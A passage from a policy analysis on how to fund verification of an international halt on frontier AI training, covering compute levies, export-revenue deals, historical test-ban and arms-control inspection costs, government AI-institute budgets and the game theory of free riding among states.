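None of these would pay for verification, so a levy for that purpose would compete with them for the same companies' money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar's tax would support housing construction, child care and elder care. Those causes have far more supporters in Congress than inspectors do. But the reference budget is 28 per cent of what Salinas expects her tax to raise, and a sponsor could add it to a larger bill without changing the rate much.

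Some of the designs would work poorly during a halt. Casar's rate would depend on unemployment, so the verification body would lose income when the job market was strong. Kelly's tax on excess profits would miss some of the most important companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and, as Ramzanali notes, pay no federal corporate income tax. Political support was also thin, as neither Kelly's nor Sanders's bill had a co-sponsor in late September.

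### Washington's cut of Nvidia's sales to China

The US government has already taken money from AI chip sales without waiting for Congress to legislate. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in Nvidia's case the H20. For the more powerful H200, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that President Trump had first asked for 50 per cent. Huang proposed 15, and they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

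Nvidia therefore accepted a rate more than 200 times the 0.12 per cent that would fund the reference budget. At 25 per cent, $2 billion of sales would cover that budget for a year. The US Commerce Department has approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. If all of them sold at the H100's 2025 price of about $31,000, the government would receive roughly $4.5 billion, or nine years of the reference budget. However, the chips may not all sell, as Nvidia's own forecast suggests.

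The legal basis for a US levy on chip exports is shaky because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accuses Nvidia and Trump of breaking that rule (Shilov, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*, 2026). He says that Nvidia's general counsel thought the government's share of H20 sales was illegal and that the company used a workaround for the H200 (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026). The workaround was presumably the 25 per cent tariff that Trump imposed on imports of advanced AI chips in January 2026. Most of these chips are made abroad, so the government can charge for them as they enter the United States on their way to China. Reason objects to the tariff in *Trump's 25 Percent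 Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026).

A levy on chips in American data centres would avoid this problem because the chips would not be exported. Congress would have to pass it, which would take longer than a deal between a president and a chief executive but would make the levy harder for a court to strike down. Legislation would also set the rate publicly. Huang talked the president down from 50 per cent to 25, and a company that could do the same with a verification levy could reduce the inspectorate's funding.

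Even a lawful export charge would be a poor way to fund verification during a moratorium. The verification body's income would rise with every chip that an American company shipped to China, and would stop if governments restricted those shipments, as they might well do.

### Objections, and who bears the cost

Most of the published case against taxing AI compute comes from economists and from think tanks that want AI to spread quickly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that a compute tax would make AI more expensive, slow its adoption, especially by small firms, and push investment towards countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. The foundation also disputes that AI will cause mass unemployment or shrink the tax base, but those arguments concern taxes meant to replace lost wages.

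The rate is low enough to avoid most of these problems. A multi-billion-dollar site the size of Colossus 1 would owe $5 million a year. A company would not move the site to Brazil to save that amount, and it would still owe the levy there if Brazil had joined the agreement. Companies might reasonably worry that a small levy would grow, since governments rarely give up a tax once they have a way to collect it. The agreement could fix the rate and end the levy when the moratorium ended.

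Economists also object that compute is an intermediate good, something firms use to make other things. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a tax on such goods raises costs at each stage of production, and the increases accumulate in the final price. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht distinguishes taxing the stock of chips and data centres from taxing their use, a distinction he takes from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. Writing for Brookings, an American research institute, Korinek and Lockwood say that taxes on AI hardware would discourage companies from building data centres, whereas taxes on services sold to final consumers would not.

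The objection that a levy would discourage investment is strong at high rates. Economists usually estimate the loss from a tax as half the square of the tax rate, times the size of the base, times how strongly buyers respond to price. If a 1 per cent rise in cost cuts capital spending by 1 per cent, a levy of 0.07 per cent on $740 billion would raise about $500 million a year and waste about $170,000. A 10 per cent levy would waste $3.7 billion. Because the loss grows with the square of the rate, the objection is serious for a tax meant to replace wage taxes but almost irrelevant to a verification levy, which can use whichever base is easiest to count.

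Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, criticise lawmakers for choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. A levy for verification would have a clear purpose. Faivre and Cen list paying for oversight as one of three good reasons to tax AI, along with discouraging harm and sharing the gains. These purposes can conflict, because a tax that discourages an activity shrinks its own base. A levy meant to pay inspectors should therefore be small enough not to change behaviour.

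Companies could also object that they would give up training and then pay for verification that they had stopped. The objection seems partly fair, but they would keep selling their existing models, and a halt would probably protect the leading companies from rivals who had hoped to overtake them.

The company that gets the bill may not bear the cost. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, so it could absorb a charge of 0.12 per cent or add it to its prices. Data-centre owners might in turn charge their customers more. In Cankaya's example, a busy pod of 256 chips earns $100,000 a day. At $25 per chip, its owner would owe $6,400 a year, about an hour and a half of revenue. If the owner passed on the whole charge, a customer who spent $2,000 on tokens would pay 35 cents more, or $3.50 more if the pod were a tenth as busy.

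Many of those customers live outside the United States, so other countries would bear part of a levy on American companies. American taxpayers would also bear part of it if companies could deduct the levy from their taxable profits, because the Treasury would lose tax revenue worth up to 21 per cent of the levy, or $105 million a year.

Congress could also find the reference budget by trimming existing tax breaks. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, so a cut of one dollar in every 150 would be enough. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute opposes blocking data centres but would remove their subsidies, according to Leddy, and Senator Ron Wyden wants to end several of the same tax breaks. Cutting this support therefore appeals to people who disagree about whether to tax AI, but the savings would stay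 in the Treasury until Congress voted to spend them.

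## National programmes and voluntary gifts

A government can pay for verification work itself instead of waiting for a treaty body or a new levy. It can start before anyone has signed an agreement, using defence or research money its legislature has already approved. The United States tried this during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Its spending on detecting underground tests rose from almost nothing to a rate of about $66 million a year, but the first station of its new monitoring network did not open until a month after the moratorium ended.

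### A moratorium that ended before its monitors were ready

In early November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They had no agreed way to check the halt. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from tests in the air, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. That summer, scientists from both sides had recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, based on data from a single underground test. New American tests in October suggested that checking for underground explosions would be much harder than the scientists had thought.

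In March 1959 an American panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years on trial explosions. Hough (2008), in *Seismology and the International Geophysical Year*, puts the US government's funding for the whole field in the mid-1950s at about $500,000. The Defense Department started a research programme, Project Vela, in September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). One part of it, Vela Uniform, dealt with underground tests.

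| Date | Months into the halt | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 1958 | 0 | The three countries stop testing |
| March 1959 | 4 | The Berkner panel recommends a research programme |
| September 1959 | 10 | The Defense Department starts Project Vela |
| May 1960 | 18 | President Eisenhower announces a major expansion |
| November 1960 | 24 | The government publishes specifications for a worldwide seismograph network |
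| Early 1961 | about 27 | It awards the contract |
| September 1961 | 34 | The Soviet Union resumes testing |
| October 1961 | 35 | Technicians install the network's first station, in New Mexico |

A moratorium of exactly two years would have ended in the month when the government published the specifications.

Money was not the main cause of the delay. According to Bates's *Vela Uniform* (1961), the programme spent $10 million in its first fiscal year and was spending at a rate of about $66 million in its second, which made it the largest earth-science project in the country. American consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so $66 million would be about $700 million today, more than the entire annual reference budget. Spending then slowed. Hough gives a total of $110.7 million for 1960 to 1963, which leaves only about $35 million for the later years if the first two went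 as Bates described.

The programme found people to fund because it recruited beyond the small field of academic seismology. Bates addressed petroleum geologists, whose industry uses seismic waves to look for oil, and invited proposals from companies and universities in any country. An AI verification programme could similarly recruit from the firms that build traffic recorders for stock exchanges.

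Some of the money went to work that could not have helped the moratorium. About 30 per cent of the money was for basic research. The seismologist Norman Haskell, who made most of the decisions on proposals, backed the science he thought best even when it did not directly serve Vela's purpose. That was good for seismology, but a two-year AI programme could not afford many such projects.

When testing resumed, Vela, a project run by the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, had a prototype station, the Wichita Mountains observatory in Oklahoma. ARPA's *Project Vela Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* records researchers discussing the station alongside plans for the worldwide network. Vela also had results from chemical explosions in underground cavities, which supported a theory that a large cavity would muffle a nuclear test. It had no network, and it had no data from nuclear explosions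 of its own because the moratorium had banned them. Its researchers set off the first of seven in 1963.

AI researchers would have a milder version of this problem, since the best way to test whether network taps can detect a banned training run is to start one. They could at least test the taps on the smaller, supervised runs that the MIRI researchers' draft allows.

Better seismographs might have improved the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to detect small ones. Better seismographs would not have saved the earlier moratorium, because the Soviet Union openly resumed testing after announcing that it would.

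### What happened to the money afterwards

The network grew quickly. Lund Jacobsen (2020), in *Seismograph diplomacy*, counts 52 standardised stations by 1962 and 120 at its peak. ARPA stopped paying for the network in 1967. Congress could not agree on a plan to move the costs to the Commerce Department, and the operators suspended routine maintenance and training. The network survived until 1996 on a smaller budget.

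The National Research Council reports that ARPA spent $202 million on seismology before 1970. ARPA's annual budget for seismic research then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, a cut of about 86 per cent after inflation. In the same decade, American and Soviet leaders signed two treaties limiting the size of underground nuclear explosions, but the US Senate did not approve either until 1990, largely because of doubts about verification.

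A later programme for universities, which ran from 1991 to 1996, had budget trouble every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part. A national programme does not need dues from other countries, but it depends on its own government staying interested. The risk that the government loses interest is small during a two-year halt but large in the years before it, when most of the research has to happen.

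### Building equipment for the IAEA

Governments can also develop tools at home and give them to an international inspectorate. The American support programme for IAEA safeguards began in 1977, the year after President Gerald Ford offered the agency up to $5 million over five years. About twenty governments and the European Commission now run similar programmes.

The IAEA lists what its inspectors need, and a national programme chooses a task from the list and pays one of its own laboratories or companies to do it. The agency tests the resulting equipment and has specialists who did not build it try to defeat it before inspectors use it in the field. A programme may also lend the agency an expert and keep paying that person's salary. Germany and the United States helped pay to develop the agency's current surveillance cameras. Canada and Sweden developed a device that photographs the faint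 blue glow of used reactor fuel under water, so inspectors can check that nobody has replaced the fuel with dummies.

The United States is the largest donor, and its voluntary contributions to the IAEA came to roughly $90 million a year in the early 2020s, although these also paid for work unrelated to safeguards. Legislators find this spending easy to support because much of it goes to laboratories in their own country.

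For AI, support programmes would suit the research part of the budget better than the rest. The eleven unsolved tasks that Baker and colleagues list could serve as a first request, and governments could divide them up without a treaty. But donors tend to choose tasks that interest them, so someone would still have to pay for the dull ones. The IAEA model also requires an agency to test the tools independently, and no such agency exists for AI.

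### Two inspectorates for one missile treaty

Countries can also pay for inspections from their own budgets. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other. Each ran its own inspectorate and had to prepare its own bases for the other side's visits, and neither paid dues to a common body.

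The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated the American share at $300 million to $520 million in one-time costs and $35 million to $75 million a year after that. Over the treaty's 13 years of inspections, the total would be $775 million to $1,550 million in 1990 dollars, or roughly two and a half times as much in today's dollars. These figures include the cost of destroying missiles.

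Receiving inspectors was more expensive than sending them, as the office's estimates for the United States show.

| US costs, in millions of 1990 dollars | Soviet inspectors at US sites | US inspectors at Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up monitoring at a missile factory | 105–110 | 45–50 |
| Monitoring the factory, per year | 20–30 | 10–20 |
| Short visits to other sites, per year | 1–10 | 1–2 |

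Most of the setup cost at the American factory in Magna, Utah, reportedly went on protecting nearby communications from eavesdropping by Soviet inspectors. AI companies would have similar worries, since a rival's inspectors would be working close to the models the companies most want to keep secret.

Each side could also decide how much to spend on certainty. The Americans spent about $40 million on an X-ray machine to check missiles leaving the Soviet factory at Votkinsk. The Soviets relied on visual inspection and flew many of their inspectors on the state airline, which saved money but gave the Americans more warning.

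Monitoring the treaty cost less than estimated. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, compared the estimates with later figures, including those in GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), an audit for Congress. Monitoring the two factories cost the United States an average of $12.4 million a year, while the Congressional Budget Office had expected $30 million to $50 million. By 1992 analysts put the total cost of monitoring at $490 million, down from an earlier range of $641 million to $1,216 million. Krass warns that such totals leave out items such as FBI counterintelligence and most of the inspectors' salaries, because the accounts treated military staff as free.

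A short visit to a Soviet base cost about $60,000, or around $150,000 at today's prices. The middle case in the earlier cost estimate assumes 2,400 data centre visits a year at $80,000 each, for a total of $192 million. At $150,000 each, they would cost $360 million.

The inspectorates also worked quickly. The two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987, it took effect the following June, and American inspectors had 60 days from July to visit all 133 declared Soviet bases. At that pace they could have visited the 400 data centres in the middle case in about six months, though installing taps takes longer than counting missiles.

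Part of this speed came from money already in the budget. The Congressional Budget Office expected agencies to pay some early costs out of funds meant for other purposes, since Congress might not want to fund a treaty it had not yet approved. Defence departments could pay for the preparations for an AI halt in the same way. Research budgets can also grow quickly. According to Krass, American spending on research into cooperative verification, which relies on the other side's consent, rose from $83 million in 1986 to $260 million in 1991. Congress added at least 10 per cent to the Energy Department's request in three successive years.

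Governments that paid for arms control inspections could expect to save money on defence. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the five agreements then awaiting completion or ratification would eventually cut American defence spending by about $9 billion a year, while inspection and compliance would cost at most $0.7 billion a year after setup. An AI halt would lack this advantage, because the savings would go to the companies that pay for frontier AI training and not to the treasuries that fund the inspectors.

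### What the United States and China would pay to inspect each other

Copying the missile treaty would change who pays for AI inspections, because the United States and China would each pay to inspect the other. In the middle case, inspecting every site in the world costs $192 million a year. The United States would pay about $19 million a year to inspect China, which has about 10 per cent of the world's compute, and China would pay about $138 million to inspect the United States, which has 72 per cent.

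Hosting, by contrast, would cost the United States more than China. If receiving inspectors costs twice as much as sending them, as the 1990 estimates roughly imply, the United States would spend $276 million on hosting and China $38 million. Including the cost of sending inspectors, the totals would be $295 million for the United States and $176 million for China. The American government could pass its hosting costs on to the companies that own the buildings. China could save money by inspecting fewer sites, as the Soviet Union did, without falling into arrears.

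This arrangement would miss the 18 per cent of compute in other countries. The missile treaty had a similar gap. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* recounts how West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria, which also had missiles of the banned kinds, chose to destroy them outside the treaty's inspection system. Those missiles were a small part of the total, but with 20 million AI chips in the world, 18 per cent is 3.6 million. The two countries would need separate agreements with the countries hosting those chips, or an international body to verify the rest.

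Allies could share the inspection work. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the United States joined other NATO members in combined inspection teams, which Krass lists as one reason its inspections were "surprisingly inexpensive". Japan or Britain might contribute to an American inspectorate in a similar way, though China would then face a team made up entirely of its rivals.

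### What governments spend on AI now

Several governments have set up institutes for AI safety or security since 2023. The budgets announced for them between 2024 and 2026 are much larger than anything spent so far on verifying an agreement between states.

| Body | Funding | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Testing models, research on safeguards |
| Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK research agency ARIA | £59 million over several years | Mathematical guarantees about AI systems |
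| CAISI, United States | $15 million a year | Standards and model testing |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Safety research |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | about S$10 million a year | Testing and research |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | none published | Coordinating existing Chinese institutions |

None of these bodies exists mainly to verify a halt. Milton estimates that the field has received less than £15 million from all sources, so they can have given it no more than that. The British institute alone spends £15 million in under 12 weeks. A government could therefore multiply the field's funding by redirecting a small part of a budget it already has.

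Defence and nuclear agencies have far more money. DARPA, as ARPA is now called, has a budget of over $4 billion a year, and a programme matching Vela's peak annual spending would take about a sixth of it. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency spends around $700 million a year on nuclear non-proliferation research, much of it on detection. Its laboratories have decades of experience in measuring an object without revealing its design, which is close to what AI inspectors need.

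China's spending is the largest unknown. Its association for AI safety brings together existing universities and institutes and has no published budget, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its members' work concerns verification. American officials may conclude that China is not serious about a halt, or Chinese officials may conclude the same about the United States because it spends so little. Both governments could publish what they spend at no cost.

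### Gifts for a single purpose

Voluntary gifts can pay for verification when an international body's regular budget is frozen. Carlson and Tilemann, both former officials, note that some governments that held down the IAEA's budget gave extra money to the programmes they considered vital. China has also become a significant donor. The two warn that such gifts can weaken the agency's neutrality and give donors too much influence over its priorities.

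Iran is the most useful case, because the IAEA had to verify a temporary freeze there at short notice. Iran agreed with six powers to limit parts of its nuclear programme from January 2014, at first for six months. The IAEA estimated that the extra monitoring would cost about €6 million and asked its members to give €5.5 million of that, most of which they supplied within months. After the longer agreement of 2015, monitoring cost about €9.2 million a year, and gifts covered roughly half.

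The 2014 monitoring needed small sums, and rich countries cared a great deal about the result. The reference budget for verifying an AI halt is about 36 times the annual cost of that monitoring. Gifts could cover the first months of a halt, before any dues arrived, but donors are unlikely to cover the whole budget for two years.

Gifts of equipment and staff are easier to sustain. According to the CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025), a French government agency lent the test ban organisation a new detector for radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions release. French and Norwegian institutions also gave it software that checks how well monitoring stations are working. Australia, France, South Korea and Russia provided experts, and China supported a research fellowship. An AI verification body could ask for similar loans in its first weeks, when it would have few engineers. Experts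 from rival countries would also give their governments some knowledge of how the tools work.

Private donors have sometimes funded monitoring before governments would. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismographs near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing on its own the previous year, and the Reagan administration had declined to join it. Donors paid for the project, and the first instruments were recording within about two months. When Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the Soviet side had the Americans switch the instruments off during tests. The project showed that Soviet officials would let foreigners install monitoring equipment near one of their most secret sites, though it could not verify a ban.

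A larger private gift took much longer to produce anything. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a reserve of reactor fuel, so that countries would have less reason to build their own uranium plants. The offer depended on governments adding $100 million. They met that condition in 2009, but the IAEA then had to agree on rules and find a host country, and the first fuel did not reach the store in Kazakhstan until October 2019.

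The same offer would suit AI research, which needs no host country. A $50 million gift matched two to one would raise $150 million, slightly more than the middle case's research budget of $140 million. The gift alone would be about two and a half times Milton's estimate of all spending on the field so far. The donor would have to set a short deadline, since governments took more than two years to match the first gift.

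Foundations already give to AI verification on a smaller scale. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, ran a separate round of grants for chips with built-in guarantees about how they are used. Longview Philanthropy has asked for proposals on similar hardware. This hardware is the slowest branch of the research, so it suits donors who can wait for results. But the focus on it leaves network taps, which companies could fit to existing sites, more in need of money.

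Tallinn also led an early investment round in Anthropic, one of the companies that a halt would restrict. He may be sincere in making his grants, but a Chinese official would probably want to know about that investment before accepting a tool he had funded.

### Whether a rival would trust the tools

National programmes are quick because one government decides everything, but another government may reject the results for the same reason. For example, according to Lund Jacobsen, the United States gave host countries the instruments for the worldwide seismograph network as a contribution to basic science, without disclosing their full surveillance purpose. Organisations in the Eastern Bloc declined invitations to join, and China and France also stayed out. The network therefore had no stations in the Soviet Union, the country the United States most wanted to watch. The Soviet Union built its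 own network.

Barth writes that at talks in late 1959, scientists from the two countries also divided along national lines over the same measurements, disagreeing about instruments, theories and statistics. The Americans had used a seismograph designed by Hugo Benioff of Caltech. The Soviet delegation argued that it distorted the signals and did not match the specification agreed the year before. The Americans replied that no existing instrument, including any Soviet one, met that specification.

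The sharpest dispute was over how strong a signal an explosion produces. If M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons, the two sides drew these lines through the data:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons and differ more as explosions get smaller. For one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Since weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, this difference led to very different estimates of the monitoring task. The Americans thought monitors would have to distinguish a one-kiloton test from 25,000 earthquakes a year. The Soviet estimate was 7,400 at first and later 3,000.

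Scientists on each side reached conclusions that suited their government. Soviet diplomats wanted a test ban and Soviet scientists found that monitoring would be easy, while the Americans stressed the difficulties. The Americans were too pessimistic in at least one important respect. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be impossible to tell from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that the true number was close to zero.

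American and Chinese engineers could easily have the same argument about network taps. If an American programme measured the hidden channels at the edge of a data centre and reported ten times the capacity Cankaya estimated, Chinese officials might suspect that the Americans wanted an excuse to put taps deeper inside Chinese data centres.

Chinese officials already suspect American hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after members of the US Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A verification function inside an American chip would openly do part of what the regulator feared, and China has little reason to accept one that it could not examine.

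Joint development is the usual answer, and it has worked in arms control. In 1988, American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, using their own equipment alongside the host's. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the two stalled treaties on underground tests entered into force in December 1990. That was 27 months after the second experiment, so a process of the same length would outlast a two-year training moratorium.

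Other joint projects have achieved less. Shared engineering can remove a technical objection to a treaty, but it cannot make governments want one. In early 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in principle to joint seismic research, but relations broke down that May after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could confirm that a container held weapons material without revealing its design. They built a working prototype but never used it in an agreement.

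For AI, each side could re-run samples of the declared work, as Cankaya proposes, on computers it trusts, so the two sides may not need a machine that both trust. They would still have to agree on what to do when the results differ, since either cheating or a fault could cause a mismatch. If each side supplied enough chips to re-run one calculation in 10,000, the total cost would double from about $93 million to $186 million.

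The taps are harder to duplicate because they record the traffic that both sides later check. Each side could install its own taps, built to a published design, on the same cables and let the other side take apart a few chosen at random. A second set of edge taps for 20 million chips would raise their cost from $88 million to $176 million. After research and inspection, the reference budget would then have $300 million left for taps between pods, enough to cover 3.2 million chips instead of 4.2 million. If both sides insisted on duplicating those taps too, the $300 million would cover only 1.6 million chips.

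Governments could combine the two approaches. Each would pay its own engineers, so neither would have to wait for the other's budget, but both would work from a common specification and test their devices at a shared site. A neutral country such as Switzerland or Singapore might host it. American export controls could be an obstacle, because engineers from the two countries would exchange details of advanced chips and networking equipment, and some of those exchanges would probably need licences. Washington could grant the licences in advance for a short list of parts, most of which are already on sale.

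## Free riding and the clauses that limit it

No court can make a government pay for inspectors, so states will fund verification only if paying leaves them better off than waiting for others to pay. Two large states with a lot at stake might pay voluntarily, but each would rather the other did. Clauses that make each state's payment conditional on the others' payments reduce the temptation to wait. Penalties are less promising because the harshest one, expulsion, would also end inspections of the state that owes the money.

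Economists call a verified halt a public good because every state benefits whether or not it has paid, and one state's benefit takes nothing from another's. Barrett (1999) points out that no authority above states can enforce a bargain between them, so the outcome that is best for all of them may not last. The temptation not to pay depends on a state's size, since a large state may gain enough from the good to pay for it alone.

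### When one large state pays for everything

This example assumes two large states, six middle-sized ones and the reference budget of 500 million dollars a year. A verified halt is worth 600 million a year to each large state and 50 million to each middle-sized one. If both large states pay, they split the bill. The table shows what one large state gains, in millions of dollars a year.

| | The other large state pays | The other holds back |
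|---|---|---|
| **Pays** | 350 | 100 |
| **Holds back** | 600 | 0 |

A large state would rather pay the whole bill than lose the halt, but it does best if the other pays. If one can convince the other that it will never pay, it gets the halt for nothing. If neither can, and they decide at the same time, each will pay with some probability p. In equilibrium, paying and holding back must be equally attractive:

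350p + 100(1 − p) = 600p

This gives p = 2/7, or 29 per cent. The chance that neither pays is 51 per cent, so the halt fails about half the time even though either state would profit from saving it. If the halt is instead worth 1 billion dollars to each large state, that chance falls to 11 per cent, and at 5 billion it falls to 0.3 per cent.

Suppose instead that the halt is worth 400 million to each of the two large states. Neither will pay the whole bill alone, but if they split it, each pays 250 million for a net gain of 150 million. If pledges are not refundable, a state should pledge only if it thinks the other is at least 62.5 per cent likely to pay. If the halt is worth only 230 million to each, the large states can't cover the bill together without losing money. They need at least 40 million from the six middle states, which could afford it but would each prefer that the other five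 paid.

Washington and Beijing would probably be in the high-stakes case. A government that stops its companies from training stronger models gives up far more than 500 million dollars a year, and presumably expects to gain even more in return. The rival's suspicion may do more than the cost to prevent one government from paying for everything. China would not trust an inspectorate that depended entirely on American money, so it would have a reason to pay for a say in how the inspectors work.

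A large state that pays alone also buys too little. In the first example it receives 600 million of the 1,500 million dollars in total benefit, or 40 per cent, so it stops spending once another dollar of verification is worth less than 2.50 dollars to the whole group. Deeper taps in a third country's data centres might be worth twice their cost to the group, and the state still would not pay for them.

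### How much monitoring two rivals would buy

The price at which the two main parties would abandon a halt is the subject of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In Gan's game a leading country and a follower both pause, and either can secretly restart. Each pays for monitoring, which has a certain chance per month of exposing a secret programme. The halt can hold only if

ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

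C is a country's payoff if both keep the halt, R is its payoff if both race, and T is its payoff if it cheats and the other doesn't respond. The other country has w months to respond before the cheating country catches up, and each country pays η per unit of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that would deter cheating, and the right side is the most that either country would pay for.

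Gan sets C at 2.5, R at 1.0, T at 3.2, η at 27 and w at 12 months. These values are illustrative, since nobody knows what governments would gain. With them, deterring cheating takes 0.032 findings a month, and the countries would pay for up to 0.056. Even at 0.056, monitoring would catch only about half of secret programmes before those programmes caught up. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk on average, but it might not satisfy a government that feared losing the race permanently.

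If one country refused to pay and the other covered both shares, the second country's cost would double. It would then pay for only 0.028 findings a month, and the halt would fail from the first day. Contributions from third countries would lower the cost to both. Gan finds that halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which a three-year halt can hold from 18.9 months to 31.8. On the UN scale, other countries would pay 58 per cent of the reference budget, so the United States and China would each owe less than half of what they would if they split the whole budget equally. The middle states' dues may therefore matter more than their size suggests.

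The deadline exists because companies keep installing chips during the pause. After two years, a cheat could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, so deterrence would take about twice as much monitoring. A two-year halt might avoid this problem, because a state that started cheating after about month 17 would not catch up before everyone restarted. But if the leader needed two months to resume training, Gan's condition would fail at month 10.9, which makes a flat two-year budget riskier than it looks.

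### Why research, salaries and equipment attract different payers

Free riding is a minor problem for research on verification tools. If the design is public, everyone can use the best tool, whoever paid for it. A large state that values the halt at 400 million dollars a year would gain even if it paid for the middle case's whole research programme, 140 million dollars, on its own. Small grants from many governments would be less useful if each paid for a slightly different prototype. The earlier disputes over seismographs suggest, however, that a rival would want to build or at least test its own version.

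Inspectors' salaries and travel depend only on the total that states pay. If Japan withheld its 34.7 million, Germany could replace the money and the inspectors would notice no difference. Salaries and travel are therefore the easiest part of the budget for a state to leave to others, and the part where compulsory dues are most useful.

A monitoring network is close to what economists call a weakest-link good, because a company that wanted to train in secret would go where the checks were worst. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) lists atmospheric monitoring among its examples of two milder types, in which either the smallest or the largest contribution counts most but the others also count. Coverage of AI chips fits the smallest-contribution type, since good taps in Texas can't detect training on an unmonitored cluster in another country.

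A state with 100,000 chips at one site would need $9.7 million of taps at the middle case's prices, plus $960,000 for two years of visits, or about $10.7 million in total. If it couldn't or wouldn't pay, nobody would be monitoring a site big enough for a banned training run. A large state that valued the halt at $400 million a year would be foolish to refuse.

The United States and China could pay for every site outside their borders. Those sites hold about 3.6 million chips in the middle case. Edge taps and inspections there would cost about $42 million a year in total, and adding taps between pods would raise that to about $209 million. But other states able to pay would notice and stop paying.

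Money doesn't settle every disagreement over monitoring. In November 2026, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, discussed new atmospheric monitoring stations in regions with poor coverage, mostly in the global South. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that they acknowledged the need but could not agree on matters such as operating terms for host countries, and adopted no decision. Possible hosts worried about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). A country asked to let foreign technicians tap its data centres would have stronger objections, even if it didn't have to pay for the taps.

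### Nobody pays until enough have joined

A treaty can be written to take force only once enough states have joined, so that members need not fear paying for a scheme that never starts. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It opened for signature in September 1987 and took force on 1 January 1989. The nuclear test ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken force after thirty years. A threshold based on share lets the other states go ahead without a reluctant one, which is impossible when that state is on a list of required members.

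In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested a similar clause on 600 students at two German universities. Students in groups of five repeatedly chose whether to contribute to a shared good. The groups could also vote to link contributions to trade, so that contributors traded freely with each other and imposed tariffs on everyone else. In some groups a single vote was enough to create the link, and nobody had to contribute afterwards. In others it took three or four votes, depending on the payoffs, and students who voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds.

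The threshold was the number of votes at which the remaining students would gain by joining. In the harder version, the threshold was four votes, and a student whose four partners all contributed earned 14 tokens by joining them and 13 by holding out. The table shows the results for that version.

| | One vote enough: groups that linked | Contribution rate in them | Four votes needed: groups that linked | Contribution rate in them |
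|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 100% | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| Second vote | 80% | 69% | 60% | 97% |
| Third vote | 85% | 63% | 65% | 98% |
| Fourth vote | 75% | 72% | 75% | 100% |

The threshold worked almost perfectly in groups that reached it, but most groups missed it on the first vote and a quarter had no link at the end. Groups without a link in that treatment contributed only about a quarter of the time. The obligation was essential, because a majority vote that left students free to hold back afterwards did no better than a single vote. The students were all equally rich and played for small sums, so the experiment is weak evidence about a group with two dominant members. It suggests that governments should negotiate the threshold before a halt, when a failed first attempt would do less harm.

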